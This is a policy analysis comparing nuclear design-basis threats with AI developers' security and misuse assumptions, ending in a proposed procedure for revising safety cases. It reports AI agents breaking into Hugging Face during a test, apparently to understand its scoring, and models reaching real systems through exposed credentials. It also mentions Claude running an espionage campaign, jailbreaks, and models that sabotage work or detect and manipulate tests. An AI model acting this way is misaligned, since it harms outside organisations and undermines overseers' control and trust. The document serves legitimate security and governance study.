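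Each organisation decides which of its models need SL5 protection. Companies can build towards the standard, but its publication doesn't show that any of them has reached SL5.

### The thieves Anthropic excluded

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 covers both theft and misuse, and it isn't the same as RAND's SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security to protect model weights against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, some employees, and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques. It didn't require protection against state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or against about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.

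These attackers were excluded because further testing was expected to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reason, unlike the NRC's private-guard test, does not depend on how hard the attackers are to stop. It makes sense if a state with its own weapons experts would learn little from the model. But the exclusion has to be reconsidered whenever a model becomes more capable, even if the attackers stay the same.

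On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the set of attackers its policy excludes. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. Eight days later the company activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, as it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

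The policy's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers any employee who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The policy therefore excludes an unskilled employee with access, but not a highly skilled hacker in another department who lacks it. RAND included insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, and its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

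Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers that triggered ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards. For AI systems able to do research, it worried mainly that the model might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of theft.

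The second reason is stronger than the first. One employee who posted the weights online could give a very large number of people a model without safeguards, and the company could not get it back. The insider threat matters even if Anthropic is right that a jailbreak is more likely.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. The reasons for the change might have been equally good a year earlier, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company changed its view of the threat or found the old requirement too hard to meet.

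### Who might misuse a model

Anthropic's misuse protections assume a much weaker attacker than its security measures do. In version 2.2, the main concern was someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wanted a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic assumed this person had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

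It compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. Fixing the year matters because if the baseline moved forward with each new model, each one might seem to add only a little to the last, even as the total help available to an attacker grew.

Anthropic's safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic access and resources would consistently get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic had to test this by having people try to break the safeguards. As in a force-on-force exercise, a good result is evidence mainly about attackers who resemble the testers.

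Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, still assumes an attacker who is a person with basic training. It also assumes a stronger attacker, a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, that could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. In Version 2.2, the stronger attacker was a moderately resourced state programme. The assumption now covers more groups because the stronger attacker doesn't have to be a state.

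The weapons thresholds also became narrower and now cover only chemical and biological weapons. Neither the changelog nor the announcement of the rewrite explains why nuclear and radiological weapons are missing. An explanation would be useful because experts had recently said at Frontier Model Forum meetings that general-purpose models could help people plan attacks on nuclear sites.

### The rewrite of February 2026

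Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the company's promised response more than its assumptions about attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before reaching the next level.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
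| --- | --- | --- |
| A novice could use the model to make a weapon | ASL-3 | Anthropic plans to maintain ASL-3 or better |
| A stronger group could use it to develop new weapons | ASL-4 expected | Anthropic plans at least ASL-3 protections for more uses; it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry |
| The model dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against state-level thieves | Anthropic plans ambitious security research; it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry |
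| The required protection isn't ready | For ASL-3, use equivalent interim measures or stronger restrictions, such as pausing training or deleting weights | Delay highly capable models in two competitive situations; other pauses are optional |

Anthropic's two commitments apply in different competitive situations. The first applies when Anthropic has a significant lead and no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. The second applies when every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and it requires Anthropic to match their protection before going ahead. If a close competitor is careless, neither commitment applies, although the company says it would still strongly consider pausing.

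Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, government had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone. It added in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

That argument could be correct, but it is about competitors, and their weaker security doesn't make attackers less capable. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, so the rewrite expanded an existing exception.

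Anthropic also cited RAND's statement that SL5 was not currently possible. This is a good reason not to promise SL5 unilaterally, but a weaker reason to turn SL4 into an industry recommendation, because RAND didn't call SL4 impossible.

Anthropic now discloses a gap between the attacker it worries about and the protection it plans. For new biological weapons, it thinks safety would probably require roughly SL4, but it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It must discuss such gaps in regular Risk Reports. Disclosure doesn't protect the weights, but Anthropic is being more candid than the NRC, which kept mostly secret what its commissioners had removed from the DBT.

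The attacker that developers are advised to plan for also depends on politics. Anthropic wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. If a state joined such a regime, developers would no longer have to treat it as a threat to their weights. Developers could therefore assume a weaker attacker after an agreement, and a stronger one again if the agreement collapsed.

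### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI starts with what a model could do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised on 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. A model has High capability if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented new ones (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and at Critical it also needs them during development.

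The revision broadened the threat to include the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their abilities, and stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company but objected that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

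OpenAI also changed its promised response. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes this provision to competitive pressure. As with Anthropic, the reason for the change concerns other developers rather than attackers. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

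Google DeepMind has mostly changed when protection applies and how strong it must be. The version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page shows four versions since May 2024:

- In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels, to identify where it most needed to prevent weights from leaving the company.
- In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection. It wanted the strictest treatment to go to the most serious threats.
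- In April 2026, it added a further set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, to the *Frontier Safety Framework*. It also introduced a stronger security standard called Security Level 2+.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April changes as an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability. The company may set a higher security level because it has decided that the same thief could do more harm with a better model, without changing its assumptions about attackers.

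### When the model is the intruder

A developer can't keep a misaligned model outside its security perimeter, because the developer is building the model inside it. Companies increasingly use models in their own research, which may give the models access to code, data and the training of later models.

Anthropic now has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI models. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act autonomously and deceptively. A developer of such models should make a strong argument that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

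The argument can rest on what the model is able to do, what it tends to do, or how well the company restricts and monitors it. The first two resemble the IAEA's tests of capability and intention. The IAEA is cautious about dropping a capable attacker from consideration when it seems harmless. The same caution makes sense for models, especially since Anthropic warns that advanced models may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

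Capability is becoming a less reliable basis for the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the policy then in force, a model that could do so required a case about misaligned models. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that capability was becoming harder and more subjective, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This was sensible, because it prepared for the stronger threat before anyone had proved it existed.

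### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Claude had done most of the work with little human direction, and a few of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its detection of such misuse.

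This attacker didn't fit the policy then in force. Version 2.2 left highly targeted state programmes out of the scope of ASL-3 security because the model was not expected to help them much, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes measures mainly against misuse involving the most dangerous weapons. But this state-backed group got useful help by using the model, without stealing anything.

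The campaign is evidence against the premise that capable states have little to gain from a model, at least for cyber operations. It contradicts the premise only in part, because Anthropic had been judging whether its model would help states cause catastrophic harm, and stealing information from some thirty organisations falls well short of that.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep studying, with no fixed threshold. The rewrite three months after the disclosure was an obvious place to add one. Anthropic strengthened its detection, but the four main thresholds in version 3.4 still don't include cyber attacks, and Anthropic doesn't mention the campaign among its reasons for the rewrite.

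### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

The intrusion contradicted the assumption that agents would stay within the test. It also showed that an AI can break into a system without intending to harm anyone. A threat assessment based only on hostile intent might have excluded these agents, even though they had both the ability and a reason to attack a real company.

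The agents did the damage during a test, so safeguards added just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's framework requires earlier safeguards only at the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It based this conclusion on recent evaluations of Astra and expert assessments, so it was not simply reacting to the intrusion. The conclusion meant that safeguards were needed earlier, during development, even though the framework's thresholds had not changed.

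Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and news reports said it would rewrite its safety rules. Like the NRC's interim measures of 2002, a pause provides more time, but OpenAI would still have to decide what its agents might try to do during a test and which defences should work even if the agents try it.

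## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

AI developers can copy much of how nuclear regulators state, test and revise their assumptions about attackers, but not the timetable. The NRC could expect attackers to stay roughly the same for years and a plant to face one assault at a time. Someone other than the plant's owner also decided how strong an attacker to assume. AI developers can't count on any of these conditions.

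People have been applying ideas from nuclear safety to AI since at least 2023. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adopts defence in depth, the principle that protection should not depend on any single layer. Reactor designers and computer security specialists both use this principle. The paper also recommends that the US cybersecurity agency check at least every one to two years how frontier models affect the country's most vulnerable critical functions. The IAEA's example of 12–18 months between reviews falls within that range.

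### RAND's comparison with other industries

RAND, which set out the five classes of thief, later studied how other industries enforce security rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined American regimes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

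They found that authorities set up these regimes believing that companies would otherwise spend too little on security. Nuclear and chemical plants are the clearest cases, since a successful attack could hurt the public much more than the owner. AI may be similar, but the researchers noted little precedent for a developer's poor security causing great harm to society. The intrusions of 2025 and 2026 provide some precedent, though none did harm close to that of a reactor accident.

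According to Mitch and colleagues, a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Requirements should be in proportion to the risk, and the companies affected should have a say. Most of the regimes had trouble with at least one of these.

| Regime | Who runs it | Problem reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical plants | US government | Officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade |
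| Electricity grid | Industry body and federal regulator | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | US government | Approvals were so slow that some agencies used uncertified services |
| Health records | US government | The investigative staff shrank by 30% from 2010 to 2023, while incidents and complaints rose |
| Payment cards | Industry council | Some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies could get certificates |
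| Defence contractors' data | Department of Defense | Contractors vouched for themselves, and audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |

The researchers then described four approaches for AI:

- Congress could create a regulator in the Commerce Department that sets standards for high-risk developers, inspects them, tries to break into their systems and suspends those that don't comply.
- The government could authorise only developers that meet its security standards for federal use.
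- An industry consortium could certify developers that volunteer to follow shared standards.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with help from the government on standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues expected the regulator to provide the most security but impose the greatest burden, and self-regulation to provide the least security with the lightest burden. They did not recommend one approach for every situation. Strict government standards may be justified if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, while a voluntary scheme may be enough if they think the risk is smaller.

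The researchers had too little public data to say which existing regime produced the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their work is therefore better evidence of how security rules go wrong than of which rules work. It also deals mainly with getting companies to comply, and a company could comply perfectly with a standard that assumes the wrong attacker.

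### Ten features compared

| Feature | Nuclear facilities | AI developers | Does the comparison hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stated attacker to test against | Mock attackers play the DBT adversary | Testers can imitate an attacker named in a policy | Yes |
| Threat analysis separate from cost | GAO urged the NRC to separate them | Government institutes can measure the threat, but companies decide what to do about it | Yes |
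| An owner for stronger attackers | The state is responsible above the DBT | A company can exclude attackers without anyone else taking responsibility for them | Yes, but the job is often vacant |
| Temporary measures before a full rule | The NRC used advisories, then orders | Agencies issue advice and companies pause work | Yes |
| Pace of change | The NRC took nineteen months to choose a new attacker | Attackers' tools can improve greatly in that time | No |
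| Recovery after a theft | Police may recover stolen material | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy of stolen weights | No |
| Number of attacks | A plant prepares for one assault | A deployed model faces many remote attempts | Only in part |
| Effect of the product on attackers | Running a plant doesn't make attackers more skilled | A model can make many attackers more capable | No |
| Threat from within | An employee may help or attack | The model itself may be the intruder | Only in part |
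| Who sets the assumption | The NRC for commercial plants, DOE for its own sites | Usually the developer | Closer to DOE than to the NRC |

### Testing against a stated attacker

A tester can only imitate an attacker that someone has described. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, specified an attacker for its test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The attacker was an AI model with no human help or login credentials.

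AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short.

Testers can repeat AI tests more cheaply than plants can repeat force-on-force exercises, so they can estimate success rates more precisely. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168, whereas a plant has to stage a mock battle. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. By the same standard, guards who win two exercises out of two might have a true success rate as low as 22%.

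But repeating a test doesn't make it more realistic. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

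### Keeping the threat separate from the bill

GAO's advice to the NRC applies at least as strongly to AI companies, where the people who judge the threat may work for the people who would have to delay a product because of it. The UK has part of the remedy in two bodies that don't sell models. AISI measures what models can do, and NCSC publishes threat assessments, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028.

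Separating assessors from the money removes one source of error, but independent assessors can still make ordinary mistakes. AISI had no commercial reason to underestimate the models. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout 2026, and progress was still faster than it expected. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months preparing the test and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

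AISI also depends on developers for access to models before release. The NRC's threat staff report to commissioners who can set binding requirements for every plant, but AISI's findings mostly lead to advice, so a developer can read the same evidence and keep its old threat assumption.

### Who handles the stronger attackers?

If Anthropic was wrong to expect that its model would add little to the abilities of the state attackers it excluded, nobody will stop those attackers unless someone outside the company does. The NRC faced the same problem with the weapons its commissioners removed from the DBT, but it could at least point to police and soldiers who might help defend a plant.

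Outside help is less useful once a theft of weights has begun, because the copying may be over before anyone calls for help, so the state would have to do most of its part beforehand. Mitch and colleagues suggest that it share intelligence with developers, give them more access to government teams that imitate foreign attackers, and help them vet staff. Their proposed regulator would also set goals for protection against state attackers, which would shift some of the responsibility from the state back to the developer.

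That could be a fair division of labour if the government provided or paid for what a company can't do itself. Without such an arrangement, a developer that excludes state attackers from its threat assumptions has described the limit of its own duty but hasn't shown that its system is safe.

### Acting before the rule is ready

NCSC's response to the Zero Energy result resembles the NRC's advisories after September 2001. On the day AISI published, Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days.

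He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This is encouraging because it means some useful interim measures don't have to wait for a full analysis of the new attacker. But unlike the NRC's 2002 interim order, the advice isn't binding.

### Attackers can change in months

AISI measures progress in cyber capability by the length of task, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

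The table below applies both rates to the time nuclear authorities take. It is only an illustration, since AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction.

| Nuclear interval | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months between IAEA reviews | 3 times | 6 times |
| 18 months between IAEA reviews | 5 times | 14 times |
| 19 months for the NRC to choose its post-2001 attacker | 5 times | 16 times |
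| 37 months from September 2001 to the compliance deadline | 25 times | About 230 times |

A model that can do tasks six times as long doesn't make an attacker six times as dangerous. AISI's tasks test narrow skills in self-contained systems, and only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, so its results understate what the newest models can do. Leaving out any single model, though, changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of software engineering.

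These figures are for the most advanced models, which attackers may not be able to use freely. Haigh expects attackers to have comparable models soon. He cited AISI reports that models with downloadable weights trail the frontier by four to six months, and concluded that openly available models would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

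Attackers' behavior has changed less than models' capabilities. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since the June warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders are keeping up, that attackers haven't yet learned to use the models, or that successful attacks haven't come to light. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat a model's test results as a threat assessment.

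A developer has little reason to wait for attacks before revising its assumptions about what attackers can do. The IAEA tells assessors to include credible capabilities that no attacker has yet shown, and Zero Energy is evidence of one. Motives may need reviewing less often. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A developer could therefore update its list of likely attackers less often than its estimate of what each can do.

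### One theft, many attempts

A nuclear plant whose security falls behind the threat is vulnerable until it catches up, but it loses nothing if nobody attacks in the meantime. The same is true of an AI developer. If a thief copies its model, though, improving security afterward doesn't help much, because that has no effect on the stolen copy. Stolen plutonium is also dangerous, but it is a physical object, so the police can measure how much they have recovered.

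A developer has reason to leave a wider safety margin in its assumptions about theft than in those about misuse, because it can often correct a mistake about misuse by changing the safeguards on a model it still controls. The margin for theft has to cover the attackers expected for as long as the stolen weights would be dangerous. For cyber abilities, that might be only months if open models soon catch up, although those models would then expose everyone to the danger that the theft would have caused.

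The number of attempts also affects what "adequate" means. The formula for a plant gives the chance of defeating one attack. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model's safeguards fail, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. That would be an excellent record for a guard force, but the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 1,000 attempts, and a failure is almost certain after 10,000. To keep the chance below 5% over 10,000 attempts, the safeguards could fail no more than about once in 195,000.

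Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers share methods that work, so one success can lead to thousands. But the developer can watch failed attempts, ban accounts and fix a weakness before the next person finds it. People who attack a power plant risk being shot, so few will try twice, whereas someone probing a model remotely may lose only an account. A premise about misuse should therefore include how many attempts the developer expects and how quickly it will respond to a successful one, as well as how skilled the attackers are.

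### When the product changes the threat

Releasing an AI model can make its users better at attacking computer systems, including those of its developer and of rival companies, whereas building a reactor doesn't teach anyone how to attack reactors. An AI developer might therefore make its own threat assumptions false by launching a product.

The nuclear comparison fails here, but the difference gives developers an advantage over the NRC, which had no warning of the September 2001 attacks. A developer knows when it will release a model and can test it first, so it can revise its assumptions before the threat changes. Other developers get less notice, since a competitor's launch may surprise them. The delay before open models catch up gives everyone some time, as in Haigh's forecast for 2027.

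The intruder may also be the AI model itself, and the Hugging Face intrusion was not the only such case. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. An assumption that only sophisticated agents can escape a test would therefore have been wrong at several companies.

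The nuclear insider is the closest comparison. Some of the same defences carry over, such as limiting access and keeping records, but others, such as requiring two people to be present, may not. That requirement works because two employees are unlikely to share the same bad intention. Two copies of a model may well share the same fault, so using one to supervise the other could provide much less protection. Ee and colleagues point out that methods built around attackers' techniques deal only with adversaries, so they may miss agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

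### The better comparison is DOE

The NRC is a poor model for whoever sets the threat assumption in AI, because it doesn't pay for the plants' guards. DOE sets the threat assumption and pays for the defence at its own sites, and some of its officials thought money had limited its 2003 DBT.

An AI developer is in a similar position but also has competitors, and developers have already cited rivals' conduct as a reason to adjust their own requirements. DOE's experience suggests that money will influence which attacker a developer plans for, even when nobody acts dishonestly. But GAO's auditors could read both the intelligence and DOE's DBT and tell Congress where the two differed. Developers need a reviewer with comparable access much more than they need a copy of the NRC's DBT.

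### Does a fixed attacker encourage outdated security?

Critics of a DBT for AI could argue that a company will prepare for the attacker it defines and stop thinking about others. There is evidence for this. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can turn compliance into a "check-the-box" exercise. The nuclear guards who relied on the DBT's number of attackers during a mock attack made a similar mistake.

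The danger is greater if attackers improve every few months. Ee and colleagues recommended starting with broad security functions, such as good governance and protection against insiders, partly because these help against unknown threats and remain useful as technology changes. Similarly, Haigh's main advice was to remove opportunities that any capable attacker, human or AI, could use. Neither approach requires a precise description of the attacker.

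Broad measures are a sensible minimum, but a developer can't tell from them when it has done enough. Ee and colleagues admit that it can be hard to set priorities under this approach, or to judge how well it covers particular threats. Every defence also rests on assumptions about the attacker, even if nobody writes them down. A company that monitors its network only during office hours is assuming that attackers will strike only during those hours, and it won't revise that assumption if nobody has noticed it.

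When an organisation states its threat assumption, people can find and challenge it. An organisation that has dated its analyses can easily follow Haigh's advice to review those from 2025 or earlier. Critics could object when Anthropic excluded more insiders in May 2025 because the company had published both the old and new wording. The chemical industry's guidance became outdated because officials didn't review it for a decade, and leaving it unwritten would not have helped.

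The best answer to the objection is for a developer to put an expiry date on its description of the attacker. The developer could also publish the general type of attacker and restrict the details, as the NRC does. Ee and colleagues wanted strong limits on public access to databases of attack methods for the same reason.

### Who could order a revision today?

The White House accord of September 2026 gives no one the kind of power over AI developers that the NRC used in April 2003, when it revised the DBT by order. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with no enforceable federal requirements. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems, but a company could have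 all four and still prepare for the wrong attacker.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day, but it mainly replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. It imposes no duties or penalties on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The law firm thinks the voluntary accord could still influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. That might matter in a lawsuit after an attack, but that would be late to revise threat assumptions.

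The administration has started to build institutions around the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). With an intelligence chief in charge, the force could help developers learn about new attackers. Officials from the administration's AI task force have also met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor with access to the companies' threat assumptions could do some of what GAO did at DOE. But the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), so the administration seems unlikely to issue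 an order like the NRC's.

State laws provide some enforcement but let developers decide how strong an attacker to assume. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, but that power doesn't extend to ruling that the framework assumes too weak an attacker. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on documents that developers write themselves.

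The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the NRC's power. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to keep the models adequately secure. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the European Commission can ask the developer for further safeguards and fine it for refusing. The Commission could use this power to make a developer prepare for a stronger attacker, but it would have to act on a particular model. The Act contains no common description of the attacker that the Commission could revise for every developer at once.

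## How would a new threat be applied to an AI system in use?

A developer that learns of a stronger attacker has to decide whether a model it already judged safe is still safe, and what to do while it finds out. It would probably have to design its own procedure, since few authorities could impose one. Researchers have already worked out several parts of such a procedure, but those parts mostly address changes in the model or its safeguards rather than changes in who attacks it.

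### What published safety cases offer

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of design until they retire the system, and they call a case that people write, file and forget "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers mostly write safety cases to justify releasing a model that already exists.

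Some early AI proposals allowed for revision. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched a safety case with buffers for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model passes those buffers, the developer has to write a new case. A developer could add a similar buffer for attackers, for instance by stating that the case holds only until freely downloadable models reach a certain level of hacking skill.

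*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also covers changes in the outside world. It helps a developer argue that a model isn't capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Because nobody can list every new kind of attack in advance, the developer must also show that it monitors threats and has two protocols, one for revising the safety case and one for taking the model offline quickly in an emergency. The argument about capability no longer suits the strongest models, now that GPT-6 Astra has solved AISI's Zero Energy test. The monitoring and the two protocols would still suit any model that a developer runs on its own computers.

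### From safeguards to risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could calculate whether its safeguards are good enough. Their imaginary developer worries about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. It pays a red team to get past the safeguards and measures how long that takes. It then estimates the yearly risk as

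R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *t* is the time an attacker spends. The function *f(t)* describes how attackers' time is distributed, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, so the integral is the average chance of success.

Safeguards lower that average by using up attackers' time. In a hypothetical case, an attacker would need 60 days with an unguarded model to reach a given chance of success. Safeguards add 40 days, so the attacker reaches that chance only on day 100, and many people would have given up by then. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

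The developer tests the safeguards before release, keeps testing them afterwards, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so the deadline was short enough. One month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days, and they leave such threats to future work.

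They urge developers to keep revisiting their assumptions, but they designed their procedure mainly to detect failing safeguards. A new attacker would change more of the calculation than a failing safeguard would. Better-funded attackers might persist for longer, and more people might try. The old red team might also be a poor stand-in for the new attackers, because the argument requires testers who are more competent on average than the attackers they represent.

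Work on AI systems that keep changing has a similar gap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring in use and decisions about the system. It proposes a pattern in which a developer argues that its system "remains acceptably safe after update U", partly by comparing the new version with the old one.

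That works when the developer has changed the model. If only the attackers have changed, no update starts the process, and comparing the model with itself would show that nothing had got worse. The developer instead has to assess the same system against the changed attackers.

### Seven steps for a revision

The sequence below is a proposal. Most of its steps adapt nuclear practice, with additions that have no nuclear model.

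| Step | What the developer does | Nuclear model | New proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Trigger | Opens a review when new evidence casts doubt on a threat premise | IAEA review triggers | Tie each trigger to a particular premise |
| 2. Decision on the attacker | Keeps or changes the assumed attacker | NRC commissioners' votes on the DBT | Give a written reason even for keeping it |
| 3. Interim measures | Adds temporary protection | The NRC's 2002 order | Restrict access automatically if the revision is late |
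| 4. Re-run | Repeats the safety case against the new attacker with the system unchanged | IAEA advice to reassess existing protection | Report results with and without the interim measures |
| 5. Choice | Strengthens safeguards, restricts access or withdraws the model | Plants' stronger defences after the 2003 order | Decide in advance which results require restriction or withdrawal |
| 6. Test | Has testers imitate the new attacker | Force-on-force exercises | Give testers the new attacker's tools and budget |
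| 7. Public record | Publishes the old and new premises and the decision | Public DBT with restricted details | Publish the reasons and any change to the risk limit |

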